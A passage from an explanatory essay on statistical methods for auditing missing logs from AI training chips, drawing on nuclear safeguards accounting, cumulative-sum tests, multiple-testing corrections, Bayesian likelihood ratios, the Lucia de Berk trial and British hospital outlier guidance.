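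If the operator destroys 15 logs a quarter for two years and failures are independent, the 1% test has a 25% chance of flagging any given quarter. Testing eight quarters also gives an honest operator eight chances of a false alarm, so the auditor has to raise the quarterly threshold from 93 to 100 to keep the false alarm rate at 1% over the whole two years. The chance of flagging at least one quarter is then 46%.

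The excess is much clearer in the total over eight quarters. The auditor expects 576 missing logs and finds about 696. The standard deviation is 24, so the excess of about 120 is five standard deviations, and the p-value is less than one in a million. Even with a correlation of 0.05, the p-value is about 1.3%.

But the auditor has to wait two years for this result. A cumulative sum, which adds each quarter's excess to a running score, can give an earlier warning. In the version that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, the score after quarter *i* is

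*S<sub>i</sub>* = max(0, *S<sub>i−1</sub>* + *O<sub>i</sub>* − *E* − *k*),

where *O<sub>i</sub>* is the number of missing logs and *E* is the expected number. The auditor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* keeps the score near zero in an honest fleet, and Burr and colleagues recommend setting it to half the excess the auditor most wants to detect. The score can't fall below zero, so an operator who loses unusually few logs in one year can't build up credit for the next.

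For an excess of 15, *k* is 7.5. If the count is 87 every quarter, the score rises by 7.5 each time and reaches 30 in the fourth quarter, which triggers the alarm when *h* is 25. Real counts vary, so the alarm may come earlier or later. The chance of an alarm is about two in three within a year and 96% within two years. If nothing is concealed, the chance of an alarm within two years is about 1%.

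Each method suits a different pattern of concealment. All three tests below have a false alarm rate of about 1% over eight quarters, assuming independent failures.

| Test | Catches 15 logs a quarter for eight quarters | Catches 35 logs in a single quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 100 every quarter | 46% | 81% |
| Page's test, *k* = 7.5 and *h* = 25 | 96% | 68% |
| Threshold of 634 on the two-year total | over 99% | 17% |

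Combining quarters reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a wrong baseline. If the true rate of benign loss is 20% higher than the auditor believes, an operator who destroys nothing will still lose about 14 more logs per quarter than expected, which is almost indistinguishable from destroying 15. A baseline error of 13% raises the standard deviation of the two-year total from 24 to 79, so the excess of 120 from destroying 15 logs a quarter falls from 5 standard deviations to 1.5.

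### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same choice between quick and sensitive tests for decades. At intervals they add up the plutonium or uranium that a plant should have and compare it with what is there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = starting inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, interprets this figure in two ways. If the material is in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero and the agency investigates any other result. If it is a liquid, gas or powder, some discrepancy is normal because measurements are imperfect. An auditor can treat chips as items, since a missing serial number always needs an explanation. Missing logs are more like plutonium in solution, because the auditor expects some losses and must judge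 whether there are too many.

The IAEA's inspection goal for plutonium is to detect the loss of 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. With the factor of 3.3, the standard deviation of MUF can be at most 2.4 kg to meet this goal. But the agency expects an uncertainty of about 1% at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. A plant that processes ten tonnes of plutonium a year would have a standard deviation of 100 kg and a detection limit of 330 kg, about 41 times the goal. Burr and colleagues say that large plants typically can't meet the goal over a period as long as a year. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, whose chance of catching a diversion is harder to calculate.

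Much of the uncertainty comes from errors that persist. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, modelled a plant of this size over 300 working days, with a balance every five days. If nobody recalibrated the instruments, the standard deviation for the whole period was 154 kg. If someone recalibrated them after every balance, it was 20.8 kg, because the errors mostly cancelled out. An auditor who uses one baseline for years has the same problem, because any error in the baseline persists.

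Avenhaus and colleagues then compared two families of test. Running-total tests add up all the balances. Prediction tests estimate each balance from the earlier ones and measure how far the actual balance differs from the estimate, which largely removes any error that is the same every time. For a loss of 50 kg confined to two blocks of six balances, the prediction tests had at least a 97% chance of detection, and the running-total tests had less than 10%. For a loss of 500 kg spread evenly over all 60 balances, the running-total tests had a 90% to 94% chance, and the prediction tests had 22% to 50%. The prediction tests did worse on the steady loss because it looks like a persistent error, so they removed most of it too.

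Comparing a fleet's missing logs with those from its own earlier quarters should reveal an operator who starts destroying logs in the third year, but it will probably miss one who has destroyed them at the same rate since the first quarter.

No single test was best against every pattern of loss. An inspector who has to plan for the pattern that is hardest to detect does best with a single test of the overall balance, but this gives the latest warning. Burr and colleagues similarly conclude that one test at the end of the year is better for slow losses, while frequent tests are much better for sudden ones. They suggest running two versions of Page's test together, one with a large *k* and small *h* for sudden losses and one with a small *k* and large *h* for slow ones. The auditor should set each at half the permitted false alarm rate. Avenhaus and colleagues warn against running every available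 test at once, because this would produce too many false alarms.

Fixed accounting periods also let an operator make an excess harder to detect by splitting it across two periods. If the auditor starts a new total every January, the operator can destroy logs from July through the following June, so that each total contains only half of the excess. Page's test avoids this problem if the auditor doesn't reset the score at the start of each year.

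### False alarms across many sites

An auditor who oversees many sites will get false alarms even if every operator is honest. Testing 200 sites every quarter at the 1% level means 800 tests a year and about eight false alarms. The false alarms may cluster, since a firmware fault could raise losses at dozens of sites in the same quarter.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to at most 5%, the auditor would test each site every quarter at a false alarm rate of 0.00625%. For a site like the example fleet with independent failures, this raises the threshold from 93 to 108 and the detection limit from 35 to 50.

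That may be too strict if a flag leads only to a closer look. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the share of flags that are false instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. The auditor ranks the 200 p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 0.05%, the second lowest with 0.10%, and so on in equal steps up to 10%. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that site and every site ranked before it. If the sites are independent, no more than 10% of the flags will be false on average.

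Another option is to keep the 1% test as a trigger for checks that take little effort, such as examining dead chips, and to make a formal finding only if the site exceeds the threshold again in the next quarter. Across all 200 sites, an honest site would exceed the threshold in two consecutive quarters about 0.08 times a year, or once in 12 years. However, an operator who learns of the first flag can stop destroying logs before the second test.

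Testing sites one at a time also gives operators a reason to spread a training run across them. Shavit raises this possibility for a government that makes several companies each contribute a few chips. Suppose 2,000 chips take part, ten at each of the 200 sites. With a correlation of 0.05, each site has only a 3% chance of a flag, so the auditor would see about six flags in a quarter instead of two. Combining the counts makes the excess easier to detect. The auditor expects 14,400 missing logs across all the sites, with a standard deviation of about 256, so an excess of 2,000 is nearly eight standard deviations. But a 13% error in the baseline would be almost as large, at about 1,900 logs, so the combined test is useful only if the auditor knows the baseline to within a few percent. The operators would also have to train one model over links between 200 sites, which is much slower than training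 in one building and would leave a trail of network traffic.

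## Deciding what an excess shows

An auditor who has flagged a site wants to know how likely it is that the operator destroyed logs. The p-value is instead the probability that an honest operator would be missing at least as many logs as this site is. It can be very different from the probability that the operator is innocent, just as hardly anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins, even though every winner bought one. Lawyers call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy.

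### How often a flag is right

The chance that an excess of missing logs reflects concealment depends on how common concealment is. Suppose it happens in one site-quarter (one site audited for one quarter) in 1,000, and the test has 90% power and a 1% false alarm rate. Out of 100,000 site-quarters, 100 involve concealment, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 without concealment, so 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct. Green and colleagues use the same figures for a medical test for a rare disease, where a patient who tests positive has a one in 12 chance of being ill.

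If concealment happened in one site-quarter in 100, 48% of flags would be right, and if it happened in one in 10,000, fewer than 1% would be. Nobody knows the true rate, because nobody has run such a system. But the auditor can calculate how common concealment must be for a flag to be more likely right than wrong, which for this test is more than about one site-quarter in 91.

### The likelihood ratio

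Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to extend:

odds of concealment after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | concealment) / P(evidence | no concealment).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which for a flag is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. It reduces the odds against concealment from 999:1 to about 11:1.

To calculate the ratio for the actual count, the auditor has to decide what concealment would predict. If the operator destroyed exactly 28 logs, benign losses were exactly 72, which has a probability of 4.7%. If the operator destroyed none, there were exactly 100 benign losses, which has a probability of 0.031%. The ratio is about 150, much less than the 1,000 that a p-value of 0.001 might suggest. Even 150 is too generous, because the auditor picked 28 after seeing the count. If concealment could have meant any number of logs from 1 to 100, all equally likely,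 the ratio is 32. Grouped failures reduce it much further:

| What concealment predicts | Ratio if failures are independent | Ratio at a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 28 destroyed logs | 150 | 3.6 |
| Any number from 1 to 100 | 32 | 1.5 |

A ratio of 1.5 is almost no evidence at all.

A hardware problem that the baseline doesn't cover, such as a bad batch, can also cause an excess. Suppose 20 site-quarters in 1,000 have such a problem, and it raises losses about as much as concealment does. Out of 100,000 site-quarters, the test would flag 1,800 because of bad hardware, 979 by chance and 90 because of concealment. A more sensitive count could eliminate the 979 chance flags but could not separate the 90 from the 1,800, so at most one flag in 21 would be due to concealment, however low the p-value.

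### Adding other evidence

A different kind of evidence can help distinguish between the explanations. The auditor estimates how probable each finding would be under each explanation, takes the ratio of those probabilities, and multiplies the ratios across findings. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and a real auditor would have to estimate them from trials and from honest sites.

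| Finding | Probability if concealed | Probability if benign | Ratio | Probability of concealment so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The count test flags the site | 90% | 1% | 90 | 8% |
| Most of the missing logs have no repair ticket or error report | 50% | 5% | 10 | 47% |
| Rack meters show chips drawing full power after the operator reported them dead | 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% |
| A laboratory finds working chips with only the log memory damaged | 60% | 3% | 20 | 99.7% |

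Findings can also help the operator. If the meters show that the chips stopped drawing power when the operator said they did, the ratio is 80% divided by 99%, or 0.81. This barely changes the odds, because most operators who destroyed logs would pass the same check. Passing a check clears an operator only if an operator who was hiding something would probably have failed it.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent under each explanation. A fault in the site's monitoring system, for example, could both delete error reports and corrupt meter readings. If knowing that tickets were missing raised the probability of strange meter readings under the benign explanation from 1% to 10%, the ratio for the power records would fall from 20 to 2, and the probability of concealment at that stage would be 64% instead of 95%. Green and colleagues therefore require each new piece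 of evidence to be judged given the evidence before it.

### The case of Lucia de Berk

A Dutch murder trial shows how badly a test of this kind can go wrong. Lucia de Berk, a nurse, had been on duty during an unusual number of deaths and resuscitations. In 2003, a court in The Hague sentenced her to life imprisonment (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008, *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*). An appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders in 2004, but judges acquitted her of all charges in 2010.

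The data came from three hospital wards:

| Ward | Shifts | De Berk's shifts | Incidents | Incidents in her shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 1,734 | 201 | 27 | 14 |

Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who advised the court on statistics, applied the hypergeometric formula to the shifts on each ward. He multiplied the p-value for the children's hospital by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, to correct for having searched among them for a suspect. He then multiplied the three wards' p-values together and told the court the result, a probability of one in 342 million. An auditor testing whether active chips lost too many logs uses the same hypergeometric formula, with chips in place of shifts.

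Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, point out that multiplying p-values penalises a nurse for working in several places. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 on each of ten wards would end up with a product of one in 1,024. If the three wards in de Berk's case are pooled, the same hypergeometric test gives a p-value of one in 3.8 million.

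That figure still assumes that every nurse was equally likely to have an incident on any shift. Medical specialists told Gill and colleagues that nurses were interchangeable in this respect, but nursing staff disagreed. An incident begins with a call to a doctor, for instance, and some nurses call sooner than others. So Gill and colleagues gave each nurse a personal incident rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with the observed average of 27 per 1,734 shifts. An innocent nurse who works 201 shifts then has an average of *m* = 3.13 incidents, and the chance of *k* or more is

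(*m* / (1 + *m*))<sup>*k*</sup>.

For 14 incidents, this is 0.0206, or about one in 49. The model is a special case of the negative binomial that an auditor can use for racks, with a dispersion factor of 4.1.

The same table of shifts and incidents now gave a probability about seven million times higher. Pooling the wards accounts for a factor of 90, and allowing for variation between nurses accounts for the remaining factor of about 78,000.

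The figure of one in 49 is also uncertain, because Gill and colleagues had no measurements of how much nurses differ. The exponential distribution implies differences that are hard to call "modest", as they do. If two nurses are picked at random, one has at least ten times the other's rate 18% of the time. Less variation would give a probability below one in 49. The reanalysis still shows that the answer depended mostly on a quantity that nobody had measured, and an auditor who guesses the correlation within racks has the same problem.

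The counts were also unreliable. Investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts and relied partly on the memories of witnesses who knew she was the suspect. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts explicitly gave her presence as their reason for classifying incidents as suspicious. At the children's hospital, the records showed no incidents in the 887 shifts she did not work. Gill and colleagues calculated how the ward's p-value would change if people had forgotten some. It was one in nine million with none forgotten, one in 1.1 million with one, and one in 1,900 with eight.

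Even the belief that incidents had become more common was wrong. The ward had recorded more of them two years earlier, when it had a different name, and the hospital's director had not told the investigators.

The appeal court said it had not relied on statistics, but it required convincing proof of only one or two murders and accepted the rest because so many incidents during one nurse's shifts seemed very improbable. An auditor would make the same mistake by proving that an operator destroyed one missing log and then assuming that it destroyed the other 99.

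### The Royal Statistical Society's guidance

Much of the advice that Green and colleagues give in their report for the Royal Statistical Society carries over to missing logs.

According to the report, investigators should look for every plausible cause before settling on a suspect. In one English neonatal ward, staff suspected misconduct after deaths rose. A statistician worked out when the increase began, and a doctor recognised the date as the day the ward changed its milk formula supplier. An auditor should likewise work out when an excess of missing logs began and compare that date with the dates of firmware updates and hardware deliveries.

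A panel of experts independent of both the suspect and the hospital should guide the investigation, because a hospital may prefer to blame a nurse rather than its own staffing decisions. The chip manufacturer has a similar conflict of interest, since the main alternative to concealment may be a defect in its chips. Independent experts can also find explanations that suspects often can't. When judges asked de Berk why so many patients had died, she had no answer that helped her, but independent experts later found many possible causes.

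The report's strongest practical recommendation is blinding, which means keeping specialists from learning facts irrelevant to their own question. Green and colleagues illustrate the reason with an invented hospital that hires a nurse and then sees deaths double from 100 to 200 a year for reasons unrelated to her. If experts call 10% of deaths suspicious in both years, the counts are 10 and 20, and the p-value is 0.59. If suspicion of the nurse leads them to call 5% suspicious before she arrived and 15% afterwards, the counts are 5 and 30, and the p-value falls to 0.007. A laboratory that examines dead chips should therefore receive them mixed with chips from unsuspected fleets, without knowing which are which.

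Investigators should also consult statisticians and report the size of an effect along with its p-value. For the example fleet, they would report that 28 more logs were missing than expected, or 39% more, with a p-value of 0.001.

### Strict and lenient thresholds

This caution lets more concealment go undetected. Suppose operators destroy 28 logs in each of 100 site-quarters, out of 100,000 like the example fleet's, with independent failures. A threshold of 93 missing logs catches 81 of the 100 but wrongly flags about 970 honest site-quarters. Raising the threshold to 101 reduces the wrongful flags to about 70, so 40% of all flags are correct, but more than half of the concealment is missed.

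The de Berk case is an argument for the strict threshold, as is the risk that false accusations drive honest operators out of the agreement. An argument for the lenient threshold is that the base rate isn't fixed. Operators who learn that they can safely lose 28 logs are more likely to do so, and the calculation that justified the strict threshold then no longer holds.

The case of Harold Shipman, an English doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, supports the second argument. Other doctors had noticed his high death rate, but the first police investigation, in 1998, found too little evidence to charge him. Statisticians later suggested that routine monitoring of death rates would have raised the alarm years earlier. The jury, though, convicted him on evidence that he had given lethal doses of sedatives and altered medical records.

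By contrast, a judge in Maryland acquitted the nurse Jane Bolding in 1988, although an epidemiologist had put the chance of so many cardiac arrests at one in 100 trillion. The judge found nothing to connect her with a criminal act.

The two positions conflict less if a flag leads only to further checks. A lenient threshold is then reasonable for starting an inquiry, but no threshold on the number of missing logs is strict enough to establish guilt.

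### When silence is evidence

Economists have studied when withholding information implies bad news. Their work is relevant if an operator objects that a missing log is only an absence of information. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost. The seller with the best goods will prove it. Buyers then assume that the remaining sellers have worse goods, which gives the next best seller a reason to prove quality too, and so on until only the worst stay silent.

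The argument fails if some people have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why company managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect only the share price. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that in a model of this kind, buyers can't assume the worst of a silent seller, because the seller may know nothing. Sellers with bad enough news can then stay silent and pass for uninformed.

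Benign losses give a dishonest operator the same cover. Suppose a share *g* of chips hold incriminating logs, the operator destroys all of those, and other chips lose their logs at the benign rate *b*. The chance that a given missing log was incriminating is

*g* / [*g* + (1 − *g*)*b*].

If one chip in 1,000 holds an incriminating log that is withheld, and the benign loss rate *b* is 0.5%, the chance that a missing log is incriminating is 17%. That chance falls to 2% if *b* is 5% and rises to 91% if *b* is 0.01%. Missing logs are stronger evidence of wrongdoing when benign loss is rarer, so durable storage and frequent copies strengthen the evidence as well as saving logs.

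This also explains why Shavit can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. Missing logs are ambiguous because logs can disappear by accident. But when the auditor asks for the dead chip, an honest operator can nearly always produce it, and operators hardly ever refuse an inspection by accident.

The timing of an operator's answer can also suggest that it was withholding a log. Kwon, in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considers managers who stay silent until investors learn bad news from another source, then release information showing that things are less bad than feared. The release shows that they had the information all along. If an operator reports a log lost, then finds it after power records suggest a much larger training run than the log shows, the auditor should ask why the operator couldn't produce it earlier.

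### A graded response

British hospitals work under a procedure for handling suspicious counts. The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP) commissions national audits of clinical care, and its *What are outliers?* calls a flag "a starting point for investigation rather than a definitive judgement". Under HQIP's *NCAPOP Outlier Guidance* (2025), a result more than two standard deviations from the expected one is an alert, which the hospital should review itself, and a result more than three away is an alarm, which starts a formal process. By these thresholds, the example's excess of missing logs would be an alarm if chips fail independently (3.3 standard deviations), but would not reach the alert level if chip failures have a correlation of 0.05 (1.55 standard deviations).

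After an alarm, the audit team has 10 working days to recheck its data and 5 to notify the hospital. The hospital has 25 to reply, and the team then has 20 to review the reply and 5 more to inform the chief executive. That adds up to 13 weeks. An auditor of AI chips can't wait that long to secure the evidence, because an operator with something to hide could destroy it in that time. The auditor should seal the dead chips and copy the outside records on the first day, even if the analysis takes months.

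| Step | What the auditor does | What the auditor records |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck the data | Matches every missing log to the register and recalculates the expected count | The counts before and after, each correction with its reason, and the baseline and threshold agreed beforehand |
| Request the dead chips | Takes custody of them and sends them to a laboratory, mixed with chips from other fleets | The dates of each request and delivery, the seal numbers, and the laboratory's findings before it learns where the chips came from |
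| Test against independent records | Compares the reported failures with power readings, cooling data and repair tickets | The probability of each possible result under each explanation, written down before opening the records, and every result that favours the operator |
| Widen the sample | Reads any unread chips, then checks the operator's other sites and the next quarter | Which data raised the suspicion, which are new, and the test chosen for the new data |
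| Refer for investigation | Passes the file to a body that can question staff and search premises | The excess and its p-value, the likelihood ratios, the explanations still open, and the operator's full reply |

The auditor should close the case as soon as a step accounts for the excess, but keep the file. If removing duplicate entries brings the count down to 86, the auditor has no reason to send chips to a laboratory. Files from closed cases at many sites would give later auditors a record of how often honest operators' fleets exceed the threshold and why, which they now lack.

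The auditor should record an undelivered chip as a breach of the operator's duty to produce it, not as evidence that the operator ran forbidden training. HQIP similarly treats a hospital's failure to submit data as an alarm, but requires every letter to make clear that the reason is non-participation.

The teams that run these audits also publish a hospital's reply alongside the result, or note that there was none. The file on a chip operator should likewise include the operator's reply or note its absence, but it should not give a single probability of guilt. The auditor can estimate how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another, but the odds before the evidence depend on what else is known about the operator. Green and colleagues accept that these prior odds may reasonably differ between adjudicators, so the body that decides the case should set and state them itself.
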